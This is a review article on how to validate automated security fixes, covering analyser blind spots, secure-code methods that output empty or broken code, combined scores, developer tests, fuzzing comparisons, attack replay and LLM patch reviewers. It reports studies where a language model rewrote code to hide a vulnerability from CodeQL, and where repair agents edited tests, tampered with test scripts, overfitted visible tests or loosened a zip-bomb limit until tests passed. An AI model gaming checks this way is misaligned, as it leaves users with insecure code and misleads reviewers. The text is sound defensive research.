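Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, measured how easily a code change can remove a warning while leaving the vulnerability in place. They took 172 paths that CodeQL reports in real JavaScript vulnerabilities and had a language model rewrite one function on each path. The model had to keep the vulnerability and make the change look like routine maintenance. With three attempts per path, the warning disappeared for 26% of the paths. When the same model refactored the same functions without seeing the warning, none of the warnings disappeared.

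Repair tools try to remove the flaw, so the 26% is not their error rate. But a tool that keeps editing until the scan is clean will stop once CodeQL no longer detects the flaw, even if the flaw is still there. Cao and colleagues point out that a project's tests are little help here, because they usually exercise the program's functions and not the flaw. Using more analysers helps only partly, since 53% of the rewrites within the scope of all three analysers they tried escaped all three.

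Lunghi and colleagues saw a similar gap when they gave models an analyser's warnings as feedback on new code. They used a single benchmark of tasks chosen because they tend to trigger warnings. In all 12 comparisons, the feedback significantly raised the share of working programs with no warnings. An independent language-model judge, which the researchers had checked against human ratings, confirmed a significant security gain in only two. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rule-based analysis is also poor at spotting vulnerabilities deliberately planted in repair patches.

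### Checking security and function on the same code

Several methods aim to make language models write more secure code. Their developers usually measured security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and tested whether the code worked on another. A method could score well on both sets without producing many programs that were both secure and functional.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, therefore ran both kinds of check on the same programs. They compared four methods:

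- SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on examples of code with and without vulnerabilities.
- CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the task and steers the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) towards secure code.
- PromSec scans the finished program with Bandit. If Bandit reports a problem, a second neural network reworks the program, and the language model turns the result into a new prompt. This repeats until Bandit reports nothing.

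All four produced new code from task descriptions, though PromSec's loop resembles that of a repair tool that re-scans the code. The 2,341 tasks were in Python and came with unit tests. The models were small or old even in 2025: five open models, such as CodeLlama-7B, plus GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o for PromSec only.

Dai and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities with two language models and the analysers CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. The analysers' results differed widely. For one model trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

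Dai and colleagues conclude that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. The programs they checked by hand suggest a much higher share:

| Detector | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama missed none, but only because it flagged every program. The sample is small and comes from a single model and method, Mistral-7B with SVEN. Dai and colleagues give the sample size as 44, but their results add up to 42.

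Whether a program counts as vulnerable can be debatable too. One task was to run a backup script that the caller provides and to log when it started and ended. The generated program contains this line:

```python
result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

CodeQL reported nothing, even with its extended rules for command injection. Dai and colleagues call this a missed vulnerability because the program runs the script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task asks for the script to be run. Whether this is a defect depends on who controls `script_name`, as with the file path passed to `readFile`, so a reviewer needs to know where the value comes from.

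### Secure code that does nothing

In another task, the program had to create files, write a random number into each and move the cursor back to the start. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a version that passed every test but didn't check the file paths, so a caller could make it write outside the intended directory. With CodeGuard+, the same model produced only the imports and the function's declaration. Simplified, the two versions are:

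```python
# Without CodeGuard+: works, but accepts any path
def task_func(directory, n_files):
    os.makedirs(directory, exist_ok=True)
    # ...creates the files and writes the numbers

# With CodeGuard+: counts as secure
def task_func(directory, n_files):
    pass
```

Dai and colleagues then measured how common this was. On one of the two task sets, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite with no security method wrote 146 programs that passed their tests but were flagged by at least one analyser. The table shows how many of these became "secure" but stopped working under each method, and why. The counts are calculated from Dai and colleagues' published percentages.

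| Reason | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method removed the vulnerable code | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| The output was junk, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The code had nothing to do with the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| A vulnerability remained, but the analysers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **69** | **20** | **31** | **63** |

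Removed code accounts for 143 of the 183 cases, or 78%. The methods also broke working programs that no analyser had flagged. Of 222 such programs, PromSec broke 155 (70%) and SafeCoder broke 63 (28%), the fewest of the four methods. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, PromSec broke 17%.

Sometimes a method added a vulnerability to a secure program. For a task that involved copying a spreadsheet, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used ordinary spreadsheet functions, but with CodeGuard+ it wrote:

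```python
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

This passes the file names to the operating system's command line, so an attacker who controls a file name can add their own command.

Newer models can also break a program by following a static analysis warning. Lunghi and colleagues tested models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on web servers that had to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets them accept connections from other machines. A Semgrep rule flags that address. The prompt told the models to put the task's requirements first, but they removed the address in 79 of 83 cases.

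A model that follows this warning typically makes the server accept connections only from its own machine. The functional tests then fail because they can't connect. The simulated attacks can't connect either, so the server looks more secure although its code is no safer. A team that measured only warnings and successful attacks would count this as an improvement.

### Scores that combine security and function

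Common measures of security can leave broken code out of the calculation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, use a standard one called the security ratio:

security ratio = programs CodeQL rates secure ÷ (all programs − duplicates − programs that don't compile)

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are duplicates and 50 don't compile. If CodeQL finds no vulnerabilities in 36 of the remaining 40, the security ratio is 90%, although at most 36 of the 100 programs are useful. Sun and colleagues separately measure whether code works, using other tasks.

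Secure-Pass@k avoids this by counting a program only if it passes all its tests and has no detected vulnerability. The k is the number of programs considered for each task, usually one. Dai and colleagues find this too strict for comparing methods, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. They propose SAFE@k, which gives partial credit:

SAFE@k = (1/k) × Σ secureᵢ × (e^pᵢ − 1)/(e − 1)

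For each program i, secureᵢ is 1 if the detectors find no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the share of tests passed. The exponential makes the score rise faster as a program gets closer to passing everything. A clean program that passes half its tests scores (e^0.5 − 1)/(e − 1) = 0.649/1.718, or about 0.38. With k = 1, some typical cases are:

| Program | Secure-Pass@1 | SAFE@1 |
|---|---|---|
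| Empty function that passes no tests | 0 | 0 |
| No vulnerability found, half the tests passed | 0 | 0.38 |
| No vulnerability found, nine tests in ten passed | 0 | 0.85 |
| No vulnerability found, all tests passed | 1 | 1 |
| Vulnerability found, all tests passed | 0 | 0 |

PromSec did better on Bandit's ratings than on these scores. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on the first task set, it raised the share of programs that Bandit rated secure from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%. Secure-Pass@1 fell from 32% to 24%, and SAFE@1 from 0.44 to 0.38. With GPT-4o, Secure-Pass@1 fell slightly, from 38% to 36%, and SAFE@1 hardly changed.

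Both scores still depend on the detectors, so a vulnerability that all of them miss counts as secure. An empty function can also score above zero if one of the tests accepts it. SAFE@k suits comparisons between tools better than decisions about a single fix. A fix that breaks one test in ten would score 0.85, but nobody should merge it unless that test is wrong.

### When every check has to agree

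Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, applied a stricter standard to three of the same methods. They counted a program as secure and functional only if CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure and it passed its tests. The tests check both whether the program works and whether it avoids a particular vulnerability.

The models were again old: CodeGen for SVEN, CodeLlama-7B for SafeCoder and GPT-3.5-Turbo for PromSec. SVEN and SafeCoder completed unfinished programs, so their results concern newly generated code. Tessa and colleagues treat PromSec as a repair method, because it reworks code that Bandit has flagged. These are the results as a share of all the programs each method should have produced:

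| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Published figure for all four checks | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Could not run | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues report that PromSec's 98.5% fell to 15.5% once all the checks had to agree. The 15.5% can't be right as they describe it. Any program that satisfies all four checks has passed the tests, so the share can't be higher than 13.3%. The figures for SVEN and SafeCoder have the same problem. They are almost identical to GPT-4o's figures, which suggests that Tessa and colleagues combined the three detectors but left out the tests. In that case, the true shares are at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, and the gap between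 CodeQL's rating and the strict result is wider than they report. (Their text also credits CodeQL with SafeCoder's 54.6%, which is Bandit's figure.)

Most of PromSec's drop comes from broken programs, not from vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed, since 60% of its programs couldn't run. In one task, the program receives a web request whose data is in an attribute called `form`. Shortened, PromSec's version is:

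```python
def getRecord(request):
    data = request.get('data', None)
    return parse(data)
```

The request object has no `get` method, so the function fails when the tests call it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure.

If a program must pass every detector, one detector that flags too much can reject any number of good programs. GPT-4o rated 79% of PromSec's programs insecure, and the two language models in the study by Dai and colleagues flagged nearly every secure program they were given. In this case the tests rejected more programs than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o's excessive flagging doesn't explain the low results. With better code, it could become the main reason for rejection.

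In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared patches by Llama 3.3 with developers' patches for more than 20,000 real GitHub issues, most of them ordinary bugs and requests. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three analysers reported it in the same file. By this count, Llama introduced 185 vulnerabilities and the developers introduced 20. Using the same rule for both makes the comparison reasonably fair, but the true numbers are probably higher because the rule excludes vulnerabilities that only one analyser reported.

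An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose each of three analysers finds 30% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 10% of secure ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for rejecting a program | Vulnerable programs rejected | Secure programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any analyser flags it | 66% | 27% |
| At least two analysers flag it | 22% | 3% |

Cao and colleagues found that real analysers tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them helps less than this. For a security fix, the first rule is usually the better choice, because overlooking a vulnerability does more harm than an unnecessary review. But the flag should go to a person, because a repair tool that receives it directly may start removing working code to clear a false alarm.

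### Patches for known vulnerabilities

Some evidence from 2026 does concern repairs. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, 65 of which came from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed the available functional checks but still had a security flaw:

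- In 82 runs, the agent left out a protection that the code needed.
- In 52, it introduced a new flaw.
- In 36, it added a protection that wasn't sufficient.

In one task, the program built a command from outside input and ran it. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Bandit flagged this patch, so a re-scan would have caught it. But Bai and colleagues reviewed only patches flagged by Bandit or by a formula for estimating risk, so the 170 don't include flaws that escaped both.

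*PatchBench* (2026) tested a range of newer agents on vulnerabilities that crash a program. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks when patches also had to pass further security checks and keep the program's intended behaviour. Nearly half of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed to meet these other requirements.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which purpose-built systems found and patched vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* tested some of these systems, and they did worse than general-purpose agents using the same model. In the competition itself, 83.8% of one system's patches and 79.2% of another's were correct, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026). A third system reached 100%, which the review attributes partly to strict filtering of its patches. These are percentages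 of patches, not of all the vulnerabilities a system faced, so they can't be compared with the 45.3% of tasks solved on PatchBench.

The review also describes incorrect patches from other systems. Some left the code vulnerable and another stopped it working properly, and a clean scan can hide both kinds of error. One patch meant to harden an XML parser left out a critical security setting. Others relied on a network packet's stated length, which an attacker can fake, instead of the length the program had verified. A patch to an image decoder mishandled neighbouring pixels, so the decoder produced the wrong colours along the edges.

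## Testing whether behaviour has changed

A re-scan doesn't run the program, so other checks are needed to find out whether a fix has changed what the program does. In order of increasing effort, these are building the project, running its existing tests, generating tests from the original code, running the old and new versions side by side, and replaying a known attack.

### The build and the existing tests

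For each of 127 SonarQube warnings, Nunes and colleagues applied each model's suggested fix unchanged, built the project and ran its tests. They recorded how many fixes failed at either step, and ran SonarQube again on those that passed both.

| Outcome | Copilot Chat | Llama, no examples | Llama, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Didn't compile | 32 | 42 | 37 |
| Compiled but failed a test | 9 | 19 | 18 |
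| Passed the tests, but the warning remained | 23 | 22 | 12 |
| Passed the tests, but raised a new warning | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Passed everything | 41 (32%) | 38 (30%) | 57 (45%) |

Of the 361 suggestions, 111 (31%) failed to compile, and 46 of the remaining 250 (18%) failed the tests. The suggestions came from 2024 models that couldn't search the project or try again, and current agents avoid many of these compile errors.

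Sixteen of the 46 test failures came from fixes for one rule, which flags methods that are too complex. To fix such a method, a model usually splits it into several, and can easily lose a condition or variable while moving the code. Tests are therefore most useful for fixes that rewrite code, and less useful for fixes that add a keyword or rename something.

A build catches missing imports, wrong types and calls that no longer match a method, but not a change in behaviour that still compiles, such as the swapped arguments in Amidst. Python has no compiler that checks whether a called method exists, so tests have to catch more of the errors.

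Tests miss errors in code that they don't run and in results that they don't check. The fix that changed a method's behaviour by starting to use the parameter `prefix` is among the 136 in the last row. To find out whether the tests check a fix, a reviewer can break the edited line on purpose, for instance by reversing its condition. If every test still passes, the tests are no evidence that the line is right.

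### How much the tests add

Joos and colleagues switched off CodeCureAgent's checks one after another and ran it on the same 1,000 warnings each time:

| Checks in use | Fixes accepted | Accepted fixes that the full set of checks would reject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 249 |
| Build | 984 | 123 |
| Build and re-scan | 970 | 9 |
| Build, re-scan and tests | 968 | None, by definition |

The last column counts a fix as wrong only if the build, the re-scan or the tests reject it, so a fix that breaks something no test covers counts as good in every row. The 9 is therefore not enough to conclude that the tests are hardly worth running.

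An author inspected some of the approved repairs and found that 4.5% were wrong. If the same rate applied to all 665 approved repairs, about 30 wrong ones were approved, more than three times as many as the tests stopped. This rough estimate suggests that the tests stopped few repairs partly because they missed most of the wrong ones.

The figure of 9 also depends on the order of the checks. Joos and colleagues ran the tests last and didn't try the build and tests without the re-scan, so some of the fixes that the re-scan stopped might also have failed a test. About 300 of the 1,000 results were suppressions, which can't make a test fail.

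### Tests that developers wrote for the real fix

Vulnerability repairs provide a better measure of what existing tests miss. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test of how the program should now behave. Two research groups had language models repair such vulnerabilities without access to the developers' tests, then ran those tests on the repairs.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested patches from three repair tools for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects. Over 40% of the patches that stopped the known attack and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new test.

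One of their examples is `range()`, a function in the PHP language that returns a list of values between two limits. A faulty check could treat a number and a piece of text as two pieces of text, which crashed PHP. The developers corrected the check, so that PHP converts the text to a number. A repair tool instead added an error message just before the point of the crash:

| Patch | Known crash | Existing tests | Result of `range(9.9, '0')` |
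|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' patch | Stopped | Pass | Ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 |
| Repair tool's patch | Stopped | Pass | An error |

PHP is meant to accept such mixed calls, so the tool's patch removes a feature. Only the new test, which lists the ten expected numbers, shows this change in behaviour.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, repeated the experiment with three of Anthropic's models on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects:

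| Model | Stopped the known attack | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new test | Attack-stopping patches that failed the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. With Sonnet 4.0, the existing tests passed in 97.3% of cases, although the attack still worked in 22%. The newest model did better on the developers' tests, but a third of its apparently successful patches failed those tests.

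A failed test doesn't always mean that the patch is wrong, because a developer's test can also require a particular design or error message that wasn't specified in the model's input. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. Yu and colleagues compared the patches that passed with the developers' own and judged a little over 70% equivalent. Many of the others were slower or needlessly complicated.

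A team deciding whether to accept a fix doesn't have the developers' test, since nobody has written it yet. Before running the repair tool, the team can write its own test by taking the input that triggers the defect, deciding what the right result is, and checking for exactly that result. For security holes, Hu and colleagues note that the attacking input often comes from fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs) and is hard to turn into an ordinary test.

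### Tests generated from the original code

Where tests are missing, a program such as EvoSuite can generate them from the original code. These tests check for whatever that code did, including its defects.

This invented example concerns rule S4973, which objects to comparing Java's number objects with `==`:

```java
// Before: S4973
boolean sameId(Integer a, Integer b) { return a == b; }

// After
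boolean sameId(Integer a, Integer b) { return a.equals(b); }
```

For objects, `==` checks whether both sides are the same object, not whether they hold the same number. Java reuses its objects for numbers from −128 to 127, so the old code happens to work for small numbers. For larger ones, Java normally creates separate objects. Four generated tests would give these results:

| Inputs | Recorded from the old code | After the fix | Difference |
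|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | true | true | None |
| 1000 and 1000 | false | true | Intended |
| `null` and `null` | true | Error | Unintended |
| `null` and 5 | false | Error | Unintended |

Three of the four tests fail. Requiring all four to pass would reject every correct fix, because a correct fix has to change the result for two separate objects holding 1000 from unequal to equal, but ignoring the failures as side effects of the repair would let a new crash through. Someone has to decide which differences the defect explains. Here the rule is about equal numbers in separate objects, which explains the second row but not the last two. Using `Objects.equals(a, b)` instead leaves only the intended difference.

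Sorting the failures takes more time than generating the tests. Grouping them by cause helps, since one kind of edit can produce many failures, as with Sorald's private constructors.

Generated tests would probably catch the lost input check in `setPort`, where the old code raises an error on `80a` and the new code doesn't. They can't show that a defect is fixed, because an edit that changes nothing passes all of them.

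### Running the old and new versions side by side

A comparison run gives the original and fixed code the same inputs and compares their outputs. Because it does not need expected results stored in tests, it can use thousands of inputs, including real ones such as saved requests or files. Given any two different versions of the game, it would expose the wrong Amidst fix.

Comparing the code's behaviour before and after the fix suits code smells that cause no wrong output, because any difference counts against the fix. A fix for a real defect must change some behaviour, so if both versions agree even on inputs that trigger the defect, the fix hasn't worked.

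A vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how the old program can mislead. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one case it miscounted and didn't pack them. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the count. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to make sure the first argument is a list.

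The agent's patch stops the crash. But if the first argument is a list, the new check passes and mruby wrongly uses that list's contents as the arguments of the call. The old program also did this without crashing. Comparing each patched program with the old one on this input would therefore show a difference only for the developers' patch, which is correct.

For this reason, *PatchBench* compares each patch with a corrected version of the program. Its method for producing inputs also works without one:

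1. A fuzzer starts from the known crashing input and varies it for ten minutes, staying close to the same path through the code. This found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per vulnerability.
2. A second fuzzer explores the rest of the program for ten minutes, which found a median of 4.
3. Inputs that crash the vulnerable version but not the corrected one become the security test. Inputs that crash neither version stand in for ordinary use.
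4. The corrected version runs three times, and any input whose output varies between runs drops out of the comparison.

The last step matters for any program that prints times or random numbers, since these differ between runs even when the code hasn't changed. PatchBench also compares only the final output, because two correct versions can reach it through different steps.

OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall result of the agents tested. It stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks and all the related crashes in 81.7%. It preserved ordinary behaviour, which included passing the project's own tests, in 70.9%, and met every requirement in 59.2%. The tasks were deliberately hard, with the cause of each crash outside the functions listed in the crash report, so these rates are probably lower than they would be for everyday repairs.

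A team without a corrected version can still compare the automated fix with the old version and sort the differences as before. The comparison can't find errors on untested inputs or in behaviour it doesn't record. If it records only return values, for example, it will miss a file that the program no longer writes.

### Replaying a known attack

For a security fix, the most direct check is to rerun an attack that worked before the fix. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a test in which the attack must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again when the patch is removed. The last step rules out other reasons for the failure, such as a changed setting on the test machine. All 23 patches in a trial passed, but the trial relied on the agent's own record of the runs and didn't measure whether the patches were correct in general.

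An attack can also fail to run. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records each attack as successful, blocked by the program, or inconclusive. Time-outs, failed builds and missing files are inconclusive. A script that recorded only whether the attack succeeded would count them as successful repairs.

Even a conclusive replay covers just one attack. Their main example is a fix that human developers made to plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could write a file outside the target directory. The fix of 2016 required the full path of each file to start with the path of that directory, here `/tmp/x/target`:

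| Archive entry | Where the file would go | 2016 fix | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Allows it | Allow |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | Blocks it | Block |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Allows it | Block |

The third path starts with the same characters but leads to a different directory. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by comparing against the directory's path with a slash at the end. Throughout that time, the first fix would have passed a replay of the reported attack. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) likewise points out that a patch can pass replay, test suites and fuzzing while an attacker still reaches the defect by another route.

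P2Patch, a repair system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, looks for such routes. It starts from a description of the vulnerability. For Java programs, this is a path that CodeQL found from untrusted input to a risky operation. One agent turns the description into a working attack. A second agent repairs the program until the attack fails, and the first agent then tries to break the repaired version. This repeats for up to four rounds, and each new attack that works becomes a permanent test.

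On 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacking agent got past the repair in 41 runs after the original attack had stopped working. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper limit on distinct attacks, because they didn't check automatically whether a new attack was more than a variation of an old one, but a working variation is still a reason not to merge the patch.

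They then tested the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen, and compared P2Patch with a single repair attempt by the same model. The table gives the average share of these attacks blocked per vulnerability:

| Hidden attacks | Single attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that also get past the official fix (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

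Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks. Giving the repairing agent only one working attack raised the first figure by 2.7 points, which could be chance. P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt. In four runs, the attacking agent was still finding new attacks when the rounds ran out, so a run that ends without a new attack does not prove that the fix is safe.

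Stopping an attack is also weaker evidence that a patch is correct if the repair tool has seen that attack. In Le and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.0 patched 62 Go programs with and without access to the program that carried out the attack. Access raised the share of patches that stopped the attack from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' test rose only from 42% to 48%. A team with several attacks should withhold at least one from the repair tool for the final check.

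### When the repair tool adjusts to the tests

CodeCureAgent edited a test as well as the code in a project that exports monitoring data. SonarQube had objected to `\n` as a line ending in printed text and recommended `%n`, which produces the usual ending for the operating system. The agent made the change, and a test that imitates Windows failed. Simplified, the edits were:

```java
// Program, before and after
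printf("%s %d\n", name, count);
printf("%s %d%n", name, count);

// Test, before and after
output.split("\n")
output.split("\\r?\\n")
```

On Windows, `%n` produces `\r\n`. The old test split the text at `\n`, which left a stray `\r` on each value. The agent changed the test to accept both endings, and Joos and colleagues count this as correcting a faulty test. That is right if every program that reads the data also accepts both. If one requires a plain `\n`, the old test had found a real error, and the agent's edit hid it. The agent received only the failed test as feedback, so a person who knows where the data goes should approve an edit like this.

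Some agents change tests with less justification. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed runs of one of its coding models on training tasks. It flagged tampering with tests in 3.7% of runs, tampering with the scripts that run them in 8.3%, and code fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30%. Between 41% and 52% of the flagged runs passed, which was below the average for all runs.

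The remedy is to check the fix against tests that the repair tool can't change. P2Patch restores its attack tests if the repairing agent has edited or deleted them. Le and colleagues restore any test file that the developers' new test will change, because an agent's edits to the same file can make a correct patch fail. For an ordinary fix, the original tests should run first, unedited. If one fails and the tool proposes a different test, that test needs its own review.

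Protecting the tests isn't enough when they check only one side of a requirement. In OpenTripPlanner, the agent left the tests alone and raised its own limit on how far an archive may expand until they passed. Suppose that the archives in those tests expand to 40 times their size and that a zip bomb expands to 1,000 times:

| Limit | Test archive (40 times) | Zip bomb (1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
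| 10 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 50 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 5,000 | Accepted | Accepted |

The existing tests cover only the middle column, so they pass whether the compression ratio limit is 50 or 5,000. A limit of 5,000 gives no protection, because the usual compression method in zip files can't exceed a ratio of about 1,032 to 1. SonarQube would probably accept that limit too, since the code contains one.

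The project needs a test for the last column to show that the limit still stops zip bombs. A file of 100 million zeros compresses to roughly 100 kilobytes and makes a harmless zip bomb. The test should check that unpacking stops with an error and that the program writes no more than the permitted amount before stopping. It should fail on the original code, which had no limit, and also fail if someone sets the ratio limit to 5,000. A second archive, with thousands of files that each stay below the ratio limit, would test the separate limit on total size. Both limits should be based on the server's free disk space and the largest genuine archive it has to accept, which the agent couldn't learn from two failed tests.

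## Reviewing what the change means

A test compares a fix with a result that someone has already chosen. Many flagged files have no tests, and some fixes can't be verified by any test suite. Tests won't fail because a fix adds a `NOSONAR` comment, and they can't show whether a program should skip an empty file if nobody has decided what it should do. In these cases a reviewer has to read the change and work out whether the program still does what its developers intended. Language models can do part of this work.

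### CORE's ranker

In CORE, the repair tool from 2023, a second model reviews every revision that CodeQL has passed. This ranker, GPT-4, receives the rule's description, the recommended remedy and the diff. It gives a reason and a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, strong reject | The patch contains changes that have nothing to do with the warning |
| 1, weak reject | Some of the fixes are correct, but the patch also changes code needlessly |
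| 2, weak accept | The fixes are mostly correct but not ideal |
| 3, strong accept | The patch only fixes the warning and affects other code as little as possible |

The instructions allow a few unrelated edits: deleting comments, writing `a = a + 1` as `a += 1`, and adapting code to a version of Python, such as changing `print("hello")` to `print "hello"`. A fix with any other unrelated edit, such as a renamed variable, a deleted print statement or a typo, scores 0 or 1 even if it is otherwise correct.

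Changes to print statements and comments can be riskier than they look. `print "hello"` is a syntax error in Python 3, and a deleted comment may have been the only explanation of why some odd-looking code is correct.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the scores with the verdicts of the fifteen developers who had judged the same 2,397 revisions:

| Score | Revisions | Developers accepted | Developers rejected |
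|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,756 | 921 (52%) | 835 |
| 2 | 228 | 83 (36%) | 145 |
| 0 or 1 | 413 | 72 (17%) | 341 |

A team could use the scores as a filter in two ways:

| Revisions kept | Bad revisions removed | Good revisions lost | Rejected share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2 and 3 | 341 of 1,321 (25.8%) | 72 of 1,076 (6.7%) | 49% |
| Score 3 only | 486 of 1,321 (36.8%) | 155 of 1,076 (14.4%) | 48% |

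(Wadhwa and colleagues put the reduction from keeping only score 3 at close to 25%, but a fall from 1,321 bad revisions to 835 is 36.8%.)

With either filter, developers would still reject about half of the revisions they received. A low score is useful because developers rejected 83% of the revisions that got one. A top score is much less informative because GPT-4 gave it to 73% of all revisions. The scores are therefore better for discarding revisions than for approving them, although discarding low-scoring revisions would also remove some that developers accepted. For 26 files, no revision scored above 1, but developers had accepted at least one revision for 12 of those files.

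The comparison probably makes GPT-4 look better than it is, because the developers worked from the same rubric. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 and the developers applied the same standard, not that the code worked. The rubric is also mostly about needless edits. The wrong fix for Amidst swaps two arguments, as the rule advises, and changes nothing else, so it fits the rubric's description of a 3. GPT-4 saw only the diff and ran nothing, so it couldn't check how the rest of a program used the code.

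Joos and colleagues call ranking by a model a weak way to validate fixes, and their own tool, CodeCureAgent, relies on a build, a re-scan and tests. Wadhwa and colleagues reply, in effect, that code-quality warnings usually come without unit tests that could validate a fix. Both points are fair, and a team can use both methods. A reviewer still has work to do after CodeCureAgent's checks, since about 4.5% of the repairs they approved were wrong. The value of adding a model's review depends on how well it can find the wrong fixes that passed every other check.

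### How well newer models judge patches

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They used 90 patches that AI agents had written for issues in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

Three of Anthropic's models reviewed each patch. They received the issue and the whole project, and they could read files, run commands and write their own tests. They had no access to the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

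| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped all three models, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. The best reviewer still accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

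The value of such a reviewer depends on how many wrong fixes reach it. Suppose that 1,000 repairs have passed a build, a re-scan and tests, and that 45 of them are wrong, in line with the 4.5% rate. With the error rates of Opus at medium effort, the model would flag about 24 of the wrong repairs, miss 21, and also flag about 55 correct ones. A person could then check roughly 80 repairs instead of 1,000 and find about half of the mistakes. The model's error rates come from Django issues, so they may be quite different for SonarQube warnings.

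Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong. For 32 of the 55, the issue probably didn't ask for the behaviour the stricter test checked, according to a model Shen and colleagues used to classify them. The issue clearly asked for it in only six cases. Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those six, which is encouraging, but six patches are too few to give a reliable rate.

The written reviews were more useful than the verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the models described the defect that made it wrong. They may have treated the behaviour the patch got wrong as not required by the issue. A check that keeps only "pass" or "fail" discards these descriptions, so a person should also see the concerns in an approving review.

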